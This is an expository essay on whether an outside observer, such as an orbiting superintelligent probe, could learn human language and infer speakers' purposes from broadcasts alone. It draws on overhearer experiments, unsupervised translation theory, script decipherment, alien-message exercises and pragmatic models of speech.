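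*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) argues that people in a conversation construct their understanding together, while overhearers only receive the result. A speaker moves on once the partner has understood, even if an overhearer needs longer. Pairs also invent shorter names for things as they talk. In a similar experiment that Wang and colleagues analyse, pairs describing baskets and dogs used about half as many words in the second round as in the first. Someone who joins in the third round hears the short names but has missed the discussion that explains them.

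People who start overhearing a conversation late lack the earlier evidence as well as the chance to ask questions. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two. They took transcripts of games in which players described 12 abstract shapes to each other over six rounds, and chose ten games in which the names for the shapes sounded particularly private. Of 196 outsiders, about half read a whole game in its original order and the rest read one in a shuffled order. Reading in order multiplied the odds of choosing the right shape by 2.24, and having played in the original game multiplied them by a further 4.35. Someone who would get half of the answers right from a shuffled transcript would therefore get about 69 per cent right from an ordered one and 91 per cent as a player. The players may also have tried harder than the readers,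 which could explain some of their advantage over those who read in order.

Outsiders still did far better than chance. In another of Boyce and colleagues' experiments, people who read isolated descriptions from a mixture of games chose the right shape 62 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing. The hardest descriptions were the ones least like those other groups had used. But these human outsiders had a large advantage because they already spoke English and could see why someone might call a shape a skater.

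Wang and colleagues gave the overhearer's task to seven AI models that could read transcripts and look at pictures. The best average score in any round was 76.5 per cent, whereas the original partners had scored 100 per cent. None of the models improved consistently as they read more conversations between the same pair. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

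Overhearers may also fail to notice that they have misunderstood. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* reports that native Italian speakers overestimated how well they understood a speaker's intent, and more so with Spanish than with a distant Chinese dialect. In a conversation, a puzzled look from the speaker might have corrected them. An observer that had worked out most of English could be similarly overconfident about the rest.

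Evidence for this view comes from a study of babies. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) had Mandarin speakers read to nine-month-old American babies and play with them over twelve sessions. The babies learned to distinguish two Mandarin speech sounds about as well as babies in Taiwan. Other American babies, who had the same number of sessions with recordings of the same speakers, showed no sign of having learned to distinguish the sounds.

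But the recordings contained the Mandarin sounds, so the babies who failed had enough evidence. They may have paid less attention to a screen than to a person, which need not be true of a machine. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a fairly generic neural network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head from 6 to 25 months of age. The data included 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, according to PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* (2024). According to Scientific American, one part of the model processed the pictures and another the words, and both represented their input in the same mathematical space. The model learned what many of the child's everyday words referred to, and could apply some of them to pictures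 of things it had not seen before.

The model learned word meanings without asking questions or touching anything, so learning them does not always require taking part. But the child was taking part all the time. He chose where to look and what to pick up, and adults talked to him about it. People also transcribed the speech before the model received it. The probe would have nobody to transcribe speech for it, and very few broadcasts are filmed from a toddler's point of view.

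### Other people's questions

The main reply to Banks, suggested by recordings of a child learning to talk, is that broadcasts are full of people asking questions. Interviewers ask politicians what they mean, barristers cross-examine witnesses, and quiz show contestants find out at once whether they were right. A dog trainer who shows viewers how to teach "away" may even say the word in an empty field, which serves much the same purpose as the loudspeaker.

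Some evidence suggests that listeners benefit from questions other people ask. The psychologist Jean Fox Tree found in 1999 that overhearers identified shapes more accurately from a conversation than from one person's instructions. In *Sound is essential for observers to accurately assess unsuccessful conversations*, people who watched or listened to recorded conversations agreed with the participants about which had succeeded. When they watched without sound, they rated the unsuccessful ones too highly. An observer could therefore use the participants' questions and reactions without taking part. However, these observers were human, and the probe would first have to learn what cues such as an awkward silence mean.

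This reply is weakest where everyone on Earth agrees. People ask about what they don't know, and they correct mistakes that other people make. A viewer might write in to ask whether a rabbit is a rodent, but hardly anybody asks whether "rabbit" refers to an animal or to its attached parts. An observer whose misconceptions are very unlike ours might watch for a long time before seeing a human make the same mistake.

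Choosing one's own questions can also make learning much faster. In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) give the example of learning where "cold" ends and "warm" begins. A learner who can ask about any temperature can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each question, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. A learner who only hears people describe random temperatures needs roughly 1,000 examples to be that accurate. But Paradise and colleagues note that such a large advantage generally disappears when the answers are unreliable or the boundary depends on more than one quantity. They think watching may be good enough in the early stages of learning to translate.

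### The price of asking a whale

Paradise and Gruber work for Project CETI, which studies sperm whale communication, and Kalai works for OpenAI. They want to avoid experiments for practical reasons. Biologists often test theories about animal calls by playing recordings to the animals, which can do harm. Male sperm whales, for instance, broke off their dives when they heard killer whale calls.

Their calculation compares an experimenter with a passive observer. Both choose from the same list of candidate translators and want one with a low average loss. The loss, a number between 0 and 1, measures how implausible a translation is given whatever else is known, such as where the whales were or how warm the water was. Paradise and colleagues favor the experimenter by assuming that *n* experiments always find the best translator on the list. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining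 candidates, 1,000 experiments can find the best of 2^1000 candidates.

Now suppose that an observation costs 1/2400 as much as an experiment, and that the observer has a quarter of the experimenter's budget. It can afford 1,000 × 2,400 / 4 = 600,000 observations. It applies every translator to all of them and picks the one with the lowest average loss. (No real computer could do this with a list of that length.)

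The observer may pick the wrong translator because of an unrepresentative sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the average loss over *m* independent observations will be too high by more than η with a probability of at most exp(−2mη²), and the same goes for being too low. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent with *N* translators, the observer can allow each of them a risk of 0.01/N. Setting exp(−2mη²) equal to 0.01/N gives η = √(ln(100N) / 2m). At worst, the best translator looks worse than it is by η and an inferior one looks better by η, so the observer's choice is worse than the best by at most

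2η = √(2 ln(100N) / m).

With N = 2^1000, ln(100N) is about 698. Dividing 2 × 698 by 600,000 gives 0.0023, and its square root is 0.048. Paradise and colleagues round some of the constants up to get a simpler formula, √(6/2400) = 0.05, which holds approximately when the number of experiments is large. The observer therefore saves three quarters of the money and, with 99 per cent confidence, has a loss at most 0.05 higher than the experimenter's.

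This trade-off suits biologists who can barely translate anything, but it suits them less as their standards rise. Halving the gap takes four times as many observations, which would use up the entire saving. Paradise and colleagues accept that experiments could become worthwhile once translators are more than about 90 per cent accurate. The probe in orbit can't run experiments at all, so only the number of observations it needs matters here, and a century of broadcasts supplies a great many.

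The calculation also assumes that good translators have a lower loss than bad ones. A translator that renders "away" as "run!" and another that renders it as "look, it's running" might fit the film of the farmer equally well. They would then have the same loss after 600,000 clips or 600 million. An experimenter could use the loudspeaker to distinguish them, but the calculation omits this advantage because it treats experiments only as a way to find the translator with the lowest loss faster.

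Paradise and colleagues list several exceptions to their result. One is counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something had been different, and the dog is an example. Others are fine distinctions, such as the exact boundary between cold and warm, and content unlike anything in the observer's data. The last is computational complexity, since interaction may make a good translator easier to find even when the observations contain enough information to identify it.

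### Shuffling the conversation

An observer still needs a loss that it can calculate without knowing the right translation. Fluency is a poor guide because language models can invent fluent translations. Paradise and colleagues propose a shuffle test. The translator translates each turn of a conversation separately. A judge then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns in a random order, and chooses the version that makes more sense. A translator that invents its output should score about 0.5, the same as guessing, because its inventions are unrelated to each other.

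In an imagined example, a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive, she objects that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the calf replies that it was fifty. Those lines make sense in only one order. Cows might just keep telling each other where they are, so even a perfect translation of them would score about 0.5. A low score therefore does not prove that a translator is bad.

Paradise and colleagues tried the test on languages where they could check the answers. They took 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little available text and had 15 of OpenAI's language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, translate the first six paragraphs one at a time. GPT-5 was the judge, and with real English articles it picked the original order 96 per cent of the time. Separately, GPT-4 scored each translation against the English version of the article.

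One article, in the Indian language Santali, was about a disused railway line in Patna. Nearly all of GPT-5's paragraphs were about the railway. GPT-3.5 produced a paragraph about forest fires, another about a rebellion against the British, and later a fable about a thirsty crow. Each of these might pass for a translation by itself, but together they make no more sense in one order than in another.

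Across all 1,500 combinations of article and translator, the shuffle scores correlated with GPT-4's scores at 0.54. When Paradise and colleagues averaged each translator's scores over all the articles, the correlation rose to 0.96. The test is therefore much better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation. Some of the disagreement on individual articles may come from the comparison, since Wikipedia articles in different languages are often not translations of each other.

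The experiment also included ten languages that GPT-5 had invented for imaginary aliens, one of which communicates with neutrinos. For these languages, the correlation across translators was 0.78. But for each language, Paradise and colleagues gave the translators a detailed definition and a description of the speakers' culture, together 67,000 to 88,000 characters long. An observer of our broadcasts could use the shuffle test to compare translators once it had some, but none of the models in this experiment had to work out an invented language from examples of its use.

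## Can an unknown language be translated without a key?

Before the shuffle test can compare translators, someone has to build them. Scholars trying to read an unknown language usually look for a key, such as a bilingual inscription or a speaker of both languages. Banks doubted that aliens could learn from our broadcasts without one. If a superintelligence could translate without a key, a large enough recording might be sufficient, as Yudkowsky's story suggests. Otherwise, it would be in much the same position as Bender and Koller's octopus.

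Three of the inventors of the shuffle test had already studied this problem with the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) assume there is no parallel text (a passage that exists in both languages). They propose looking for a simple rule that turns everything in the unknown language into plausible statements in a known one.

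### A food chain in Welsh

Suppose an English speaker who knows no Welsh has three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

The English speaker also knows that sharks eat salmon, sharks eat sharks, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysids, which are tiny shrimp-like animals. Nobody has matched the Welsh sentences to these facts.

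*Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and sharks are the only animals on the English list that eat their own kind, so *siarc* should mean "shark". *Siarc* also appears with *eog*, and the only other animal that the English facts link with sharks is salmon, so *eog* means "salmon". *Bennog* must then mean "herring", the remaining animal linked with salmon. Since salmon don't eat sharks, the sentence *bwytaodd siarc eog* shows that Welsh puts the verb first, then the eater, then the eaten.

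Trying every combination gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to match the three Welsh animals with three of the four English ones, and two possible orders for eater and eaten, which makes 48 candidates. Only one of them turns all three Welsh sentences into known facts. The method doesn't rely on the likeness between *siarc* and "shark", and would work just as well with numbers in place of the Welsh words. Without the sentence about cannibal sharks, four candidates would fit, because the Welsh chain of three animals could start with sharks or with salmon and run in either direction.

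Even the successful translation is only roughly right. *Bwytaodd* is closer to "ate" than to "eat", but no one could tell that from the three sentences.

The method also depends on each word having the same meaning every time. Without this constraint, the English speaker could pair the three Welsh sentences with different English facts in 24 ways, all of which would produce true statements.

In the general version, the observer chooses the translator *f* that makes this product as large as possible:

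ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ))

Here x₁ to xₘ are the texts in the unknown language, and f(x) is the translation of text x. The prior ρ gives the probability that these speakers would say something with that meaning, and the observer needs it before translating anything.

Ordinary English text is a poor prior for what whales would say. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid." When Goldwasser and colleagues put "A sperm whale said:" in front of each sentence, the squid sentence became more than 5,000 times as probable as the cheeseburger one.

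A good prior can also expose mistakes that look harmless at first. Suppose a whale says it has just come back from the reef, and a translator renders "reef" as "ocean basin". The sentence still sounds fine, but if the whale then mentions the sea turtles there, the translation becomes unlikely, because sea turtles don't live at the bottom of the ocean. A translator that also changed the turtles into something else would have to keep making changes to stay consistent, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect this "web of deceit" to be detected eventually.

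### How much common ground is enough

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two limits on how often the chosen translator will be wrong. One of them generalises the food chain:

error ≤ O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) )

The known language has words for *n* things, and the unknown language has words for *r* of them. On average, *d* facts link each thing to the others, and the observer has *m* sentences. The common ground, α, is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the two languages are bound to agree about a given possible fact, such as "sharks eat herring". Otherwise, a separate toss of a weighted coin for each language determines whether the fact holds in that language. The O means "at most some constant times", and the limit holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

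Collecting more sentences reduces the square-root term but not log n / (α²d), which does not depend on *m*. If cod and haddock had the same prey and predators, no number of sentences about who eats whom would show which word meant cod. The observer would need other kinds of facts, such as colour or depth, which would increase *d*. If the common ground halves, α² falls to a quarter, so the observer needs four times as many facts about each thing to keep this part of the error the same.

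A rich language is therefore easier to translate than a poor one, for much the same reason that it was hard to imagine a community speaking Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English\*. When every word has many connections, few words can be swapped unnoticed. The formula may also explain why the octopus has such difficulty. It has plenty of messages but knows almost nothing about islands, so it shares very little common ground with people discussing coconuts. The probe in orbit shares more, because it can see coastlines and weather, and television shows it what people eat.

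The other limit assumes nothing about words or grammar in the unknown language. It relies on the fact that some statements, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in any language. This time α is the share of possible texts that are nonsense in both languages. A wrong translation is more or less a random text, so it has a probability α of being nonsense and giving the translator away. A translator that gets a share *e* of texts wrong will therefore survive *m* texts with a probability of about exp(−αem). With |Θ| candidate translators, one this bad will probably survive unless αem is greater than ln |Θ|. The error of the chosen translator is therefore of the order of

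ln |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|))

where |T| is the number of different texts that the speakers produce. Once the observer has heard them all, hearing them again does not help.

This limit suggests that broadcasts could supply enough data. Suppose the candidates are all the dictionaries that pair 10,000 unknown words with 10,000 known ones, so ln |Θ| is about 82,000, and a tenth of possible texts are nonsense. With the constants from the full theorem, about 49 million texts would guarantee an error below 10 per cent if the language were rich enough. A talk radio station that broadcast ten sentences a minute would supply them in a little over nine years. The guarantee based on facts is much weaker. If α is 0.5 and half of all possible facts are true, it doesn't guarantee an error below 10 per cent until both languages cover about 255,000 things, however many sentences the observer has.

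Both limits assume that the right translator is among the candidates. The limit based on nonsense also assumes that the nonsense is scattered at random, so that wrong translations repeatedly produce it. Quine's alternative translations would go undetected, because a consistent account of attached rabbit parts contains no more nonsense than one of rabbits. Goldwasser and colleagues define an error as a disagreement with an imaginary mermaid fluent in both whale and English. Quine would presumably have doubted that two speakers fluent in both languages had to translate the same way.

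Goldwasser and colleagues tested both limits on small artificial languages. In the version based on facts, the known language covered only ten things, so a program could try every mapping (at most about 3.6 million). It made fewer errors when the languages agreed on more facts and when the unknown language covered more of the ten things. In the version based on nonsense, the program had to pick the right translator from 100,000 random ones. It did better when the languages had more nonsense in common.

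These tests confirm the pattern the theorems predict, but they avoid the search problem by using only ten things. With 50, there would be about 3 × 10^64 mappings to try. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that their limits ignore computing time. They also raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

### Trials without parallel text

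Programs can already translate between some pairs of human languages without parallel text. According to *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026), they usually begin by finding a shared set of coordinates for the words of both languages. They are then trained to repair damaged sentences, and to translate sentences into the other language and back. The repair training teaches them what normal sentences look like, which they need because a program could get a perfect round-trip score by translating "cat" as *chien* ("dog") and *chien* back as "cat".

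The method is still improving, though recent gains are small. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) trained several models on the same pair of languages, each with a different third language added. They averaged the models' predictions and used the results as extra training material. Scores on chrF, a 100-point scale that compares short runs of characters with a reference translation, rose by an average of 1.7 points when translating from English and 0.67 when translating into it.

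English and French are a very favourable case, because their speakers have the same kind of body and live on the same planet. A language invented by AI systems is a harder test, and *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) uses such a language. One program looked at a photograph and sent six symbols to another, which had to pick out that photograph from ten. The programs started without a language and developed one that let the receiver choose correctly about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a translator on the messages and on English captions, without showing it which captions matched which messages.

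The best of these languages scored 9.21 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human translator's. Messages from untrained programs scored 0.07. Chinese captions translated with the same method scored 5.65, perhaps because there were fewer of them. The translations usually got the main subject right but were unreliable about details, and one added a mouse that was not in the photograph.

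This shows that a translator can recover some of what an invented language refers to. But the English captions described the same collection of photographs as the messages, which gave the translator an almost ideal prior. The image-processing program had also been trained on pictures sorted into human categories. Even a perfect caption would leave out the purpose of a message. A message translated as "a giraffe in a field" was meant to get the receiver to choose that picture, which can be learned only from the rules of the game.

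Translation between the internal codes of AI models has worked much better. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that turn a whole passage into a list of several hundred numbers. Different models give the same passage completely different numbers. The paper's program, vec2vec, learned to convert one model's lists into the other's from a million lists from each model, made from different passages. Its training required three things: the converted lists had to look like the second model's own, converting them back had to restore the originals, and passages with similar lists had to still have similar lists after conversion.

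To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues converted the lists for 65,536 new passages, in batches of 8,192. They then checked whether each converted list was closer to the second model's list for the same passage than to any other in the batch. It was for between 82 and 100 per cent of passages, depending on the models, whereas a guess would be right about once in 8,192 tries. Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of training data. For one pair of models, it was 1 per cent with 10,000 lists from the first model and 81 per cent with 50,000.

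vec2vec did less well on unfamiliar subjects. After training on questions and Wikipedia articles, it matched medical records correctly between 1 and 60 per cent of the time when the two models had different underlying designs. With a model that had learned partly from pictures, the accuracy for ordinary text ranged from almost nothing to 72 per cent. As with the matching of words and pictures, people had produced all the data, so the results are little guide to aliens. And vec2vec only translates one code into another. The researchers could read the results because they already had a working copy of the second model and knew English.

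### Scripts with and without an anchor

Deciphering ancient writing is the best human test of learning from a record whose authors cannot answer questions. According to Stuff South Africa's *Cracking the code* (2026), every ancient language deciphered so far needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known related language. Egyptian hieroglyphs had the Rosetta Stone. Linear B, a Bronze Age script from Crete and mainland Greece, had no bilingual text, so its decipherment shows how far people can get without one.

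Alice Kober, a professor at Brooklyn College, and later the architect Michael Ventris looked for patterns in where the signs of Linear B appeared and how word endings changed. In 1952 Ventris announced on BBC radio that the language was Greek. Judson explains in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* that Ventris had assigned sounds to only about two-thirds of the signs by then, and that scholars are still unsure about nearly a sixth of them. The tablets turned out to list workers and their trades, along with goods such as elm and willow wheels.

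The tablets were not meant for Ventris, but their purpose is fairly clear, because a list of wheels sorted by type of wood is probably an inventory. So a reader can sometimes infer why people wrote something without asking them. But Ventris knew Greek and had a good idea of what a palace would need to record. Even if an alien could follow the same patterns, it would not know Greek and so could not recognise the language.

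Linear A, an older script from Crete, shares about 60 signs with Linear B, so scholars can guess how much of it sounded, but they don't know what language it records. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reports that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught engineer, believes the language of Linear A is an extinct relative of Hebrew. Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim in June 2026. If Di Mino is right, deciphering Linear A will also have depended on a known related language.

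The Indus script, from what is now Pakistan and northwest India, is even harder to decipher. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), a typical inscription has about five signs, there is no bilingual text, and nobody knows what language the writers spoke. Some scholars doubt that the signs record a language. The longest inscription has fewer than 30 signs, according to Discover magazine, and researchers count between 400 and 700 different signs. *Cracking the Indus Script* (Robinson, 2015) counts more than 100 claimed decipherments since the 1920s.

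In November 2026 Siva Raj, a data scientist, proposed another decipherment. Working with the AI model Claude, he and a collaborator assumed that most signs stood for whole words and that many seals carried names and titles. They tried readings in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and reported that Tamil fitted best. They also tested the method on scrambled signs, which should produce no readings if the method is sound. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, then ran the same code with Japanese and got a reading of a seal in that language too.

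Garlapati's result is a serious problem for the claim. Scrambling the signs guards against finding patterns in any jumble, but not against choosing names that happen to suit the pictures. By a rough calculation, a decipherer who could assign any of 1,000 words to each of 400 signs would have 10^1200 possible readings to choose from. If a tenth of texts were nonsense, Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem would require about 1.7 million different inscriptions to guarantee an error below 10 per cent, but archaeologists have found only a few thousand.

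The failure to read these scripts is therefore weak evidence about whether a superintelligence could understand our broadcasts. It would have millions of times as much text, much of it with pictures. Its only disadvantage would be that no human language is likely to be related to its own, so it would have to use what it knew about the world as an anchor instead.

### Messages built for strangers

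People have also composed messages for readers with no human language. In April 2016 the astrophysicist René Heller posted an invented alien message online, along with six questions about its senders. Its length, 1,902,341 bits, is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, which suggested seven pictures, each 359 by 757. By early June, 66 people or teams had answered correctly, working out, for instance, that the aliens were typically 2.45 metres tall and lived for 180 years. About 30 others had sent answers that were not completely right.

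The message even contained some evidence of purpose. Its unit of time was 50 years, which is how long the signal would have taken to reach Earth. Heller pointed out that senders who used that unit must have known about us and meant the message for us. But the contestants were human, and they knew from the questions to look for things like height and lifespan. They were also asked what kind of object the aliens lived on. The picture showed four planets or moons, one of them apparently inhabited, and Heller admitted he did not know the answer.

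A receiver may not need prime numbers to recover the shape of a picture. In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope sent 1,679 bits into space, the product of the primes 23 and 73, which form a picture when arranged in rows of 23. In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried many widths and measured how complicated each resulting picture was. A vertical line breaks into scattered dots at the wrong width, but at 23 the parts line up and the picture becomes much simpler.

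*Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes one of the measures. The researchers cut each candidate picture into patches and used a catalogue of the outputs of trillions of tiny computer programs to count how many programs produced each patch. Simple patterns come from more programs than complicated ones, so the count serves as a simplicity prior. It works well here but is fragile on a message this short. The correct width still stood out when the researchers replaced 3 per cent of the bits with random ones, but not when they replaced more.

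Displaying the Arecibo message at the right width does not reveal what the picture shows. The picture includes rough drawings of a person, a DNA molecule and the telescope, and Zenil and colleagues think their meaning would be "essentially impossible to recognise" without human context. Hutson makes the same point about a message from aliens, in which a shape could be a body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge. Zenil and colleagues also warn that outsiders may be unable to make sense of signals a civilisation sends for its own purposes, which would include nearly all of our broadcasts. That seems too pessimistic about television, which shows the same kinds of object millions of times from different angles, while the Arecibo message has a single stick figure.

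The artist Daniela de Paulis staged a more realistic rehearsal, *A Sign in Space*. On 24 May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent Earth a message that she and her colleagues had composed as if it came from aliens. Volunteers extracted it from the radio signal in about ten days and found an image of white dots on a black background. About a year later, Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli worked out what to do with the dots. They treated them as the starting position of a cellular automaton, the kind of rule-driven pattern that the scientists in Yudkowsky's story also considered. After thousands of steps, the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids, which are building blocks of proteins.

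The Chaffins could recognise the amino acids because the diagrams showed them the way human chemists draw them. But the diagrams did not show whether the imaginary senders were describing their own bodies, asking about ours or offering a recipe, and de Paulis left that question open.

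## Can an observer tell what a broadcast was meant to do?

Even an observer that understood English perfectly would have to work out what the sender was trying to do, a question de Paulis left open. One way to answer it is to apply inverse planning to speech.

### What a listener learns from "some"

The rational speech act model does this by simulating how speakers and listeners reason about each other. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes a basic version with three imaginary people: a literal listener, a speaker and a pragmatic listener.

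Suppose a newsreader says after a snowstorm that "some roads are open". This is literally true even if all the roads are open, but most people will take it to mean that some are closed. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that either all the roads are open or only some are, that the two cases are equally likely, and that the newsreader can say only "some" or "all".

The literal listener considers only the literal meaning of words. "Some" is true in both cases, so a listener who hears it gives each a probability of 0.5. "All" is true in only one case, so the listener gives that case a probability of 1.

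The speaker knows the truth and wants the literal listener to know it too. She chooses her words by this rule:

P(words | truth) ∝ exp(a × [log P(truth | words) − cost])

Here P(truth | words) is the probability the literal listener gives to the truth after hearing the words. The cost is the effort of saying them, and *a* is the speaker's reliability, like *b* in the bakery example. If *a* is 1 and the cost is 0, the speaker chooses words in proportion to P(truth | words). When all the roads are open, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 0.5, so she says "all" twice as often as "some".

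| What is true | Speaker says "some" | Speaker says "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Only some roads are open | 1 | 0 |
| All roads are open | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The pragmatic listener hears "some" and multiplies each starting probability by the figure in the "some" column. This gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for only some roads being closed and 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17 for all of them, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The listener infers that probably only some of the roads are closed, because the newsreader didn't say "all".

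The figure rises to 0.94 if *a* is 4, and is 0.83 if the speaker is talking to a pragmatic listener instead of a literal one, which may be more realistic. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that choosing words for a listener who attends only to their literal meaning makes sense only in a language that has no other kind of meaning.

The speaker's knowledge matters too. A newsreader who has heard from only half the county may say "some" because that is all she can confirm, which makes the word much weaker evidence that any road is closed. Psychologists and AI researchers test for this. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes a test of whether "some" is more likely to suggest "not all" when the speaker has complete knowledge.

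The speaker's aim matters most here, because her words help the listener only as far as the listener knows what she is trying to do. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the newsreader says "some" whatever the truth, perhaps because the police want people to stay at home. The probability that she says "some" when all the roads are open is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.67, and the listener's confidence that some are closed falls from 0.75 to 0.6. If she is certain to say "some" whatever the truth, the listener's confidence falls to 0.5, its level before the broadcast.

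An observer that could see the roads could work out her aim. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that she always says "some". If it sees that all the roads were open when she said it, the probability rises to 0.75, and after a second such day it reaches 0.9. Scontras and colleagues describe a similar result for white lies. Given what someone says about a friend's haircut and what she thinks of it, a version of their model can infer how much she cares about the friend's feelings. Given what she says and how much she cares, it can infer what she thinks of the haircut. An observer with only her words can explain them by different combinations of opinion and concern, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can explain the same behavior by different combinations of wants and mistakes.

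### Recognising the genre

In a hospital drama, a surgeon tells a patient that she has a month to live. The character wants to break the news gently, but the scriptwriter wants viewers to cry and to watch again next week. Broadcasts contain plenty of evidence that nobody is really ill. The credits name the actress who played the patient, reviewers criticize her acting, and a few days later she appears healthy on a chat show. Similarly, when a film shows aliens destroying New York, the next day's news doesn't report it. The observer would find it harder to tell how realistic the drama was, because a writer who wants viewers to cry has little reason to be accurate about how surgeons talk.

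Nothing like a film's credits marks irony, so the observer has to recognize it from what it knows about the world. Scontras and colleagues explain how this works for exaggeration with the example of someone who says that a cup of coffee cost a million dollars. That price is almost impossible, so she is probably not trying to report it. She may instead be trying to convey how she felt about the price, and anyone who paid a million dollars for coffee would be annoyed. The listener concludes that the coffee was expensive and that she is annoyed. Similar reasoning lets a listener understand someone who says "It's terrible out" on a beautiful day. The observer could learn the usual price of coffee from advertisements and could look at the weather.

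A false statement can also be a lie or a mistake. In an example from *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*, a computer system has made David unhappy by deleting a directory, and Simon tells the system the opposite. The system treats this as irony only after inferring that Simon knows David is unhappy and expects the system to know it too. Even then, Simon's purpose may be unclear. According to *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (2022), researchers have variously argued that people use irony to be polite, soften criticism, amuse, and protect themselves, since a speaker can always deny the ironic meaning.

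Advertisements are easier to spot because they name a product and run repeatedly, but the observer still has to decide how much of them to believe. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) gives the speaker in the rational speech act model a second aim, which is to make the listener believe a particular thing whether or not it is true. A weak argument from such a speaker can backfire. If an advertisement's strongest claim about a car is that it comes in nine colours, viewers may suspect that the car is neither fast nor reliable.

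Barnett and colleagues tested this on 723 people with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. Participants judged whether the sticks' average length was above or below five inches. Two contestants could see all the sticks and reveal one each. One earned a reward if the participant chose "longer" and the other if the participant chose "shorter", and everybody knew this. A six-inch stick from the contestant who wanted "longer" is weak evidence for "longer". Two thirds of the participants had said they expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first, and they took a weak stick as evidence for the other side. Their average rating was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining participants averaged 50.1. People also adjust for motives outside the laboratory. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that they find research less credible when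 they learn it was privately funded. An observer could check some advertisers' claims against consumer programmes and regulators' rulings, but it would seldom find out whether the advertisers had believed them.

During the Second World War, analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission studied German propaganda for signs of what the Nazis would do next. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1955) examined their methods, and a later book by George compared their conclusions with German documents that became available after the war. According to the CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of that book, British analysts did particularly well with German promises of retaliation. They assumed that the propagandists would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power, so they concluded that Germany had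 some sort of new weapon. They also assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would avoid promising retaliation too far in advance, which helped them estimate when it would come.

Both inferences relied on an idea of what Goebbels wanted from his own audience. The analysts also had to know what to look for. Nobody had told the Americans to look for signs of German concern about North Africa, so they kept looking for clues to a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. A superintelligence could search for everything at once. It could also compare what a government told its own citizens with what it told the enemy, and both with what happened next. But as George recognised, leaders may decide not to prepare the public for an action at all, leaving no propaganda to analyse.

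The rational speech act model doesn't fit rituals well. At a wedding, two people announce that they want to marry each other, but the guests already know this, so the basic model can't explain why anyone makes the announcement. An observer might recognise a ritual because it conveys no new information and because people insist on the exact words, as when a registrar makes a groom repeat a line he got wrong. The observer could learn what the ceremony does from later events, since the couple may share a name afterwards or need a court to separate them. But the observer couldn't tell from the vows alone whether the groom believes in them or is mainly trying to please his family, because he would say the same words either way.

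Many of these clues are broadcasts too, so the observer also has to judge their purpose. A review is evidence that a film exists and is fiction only if the review is serious, and comedians sometimes review films that nobody has made. The observer could start with programmes it can check directly, such as weather reports, and then place more trust in sources that agree with them. This would work better for establishing public facts, such as whether New York is still standing, than for working out private thoughts, such as what a groom was thinking.

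### When speaker and audience want different things

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing, and nobody can verify it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can reveal when the sender and the audience want different things. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in one of the proofs and corrected it, but the theorem stands.)

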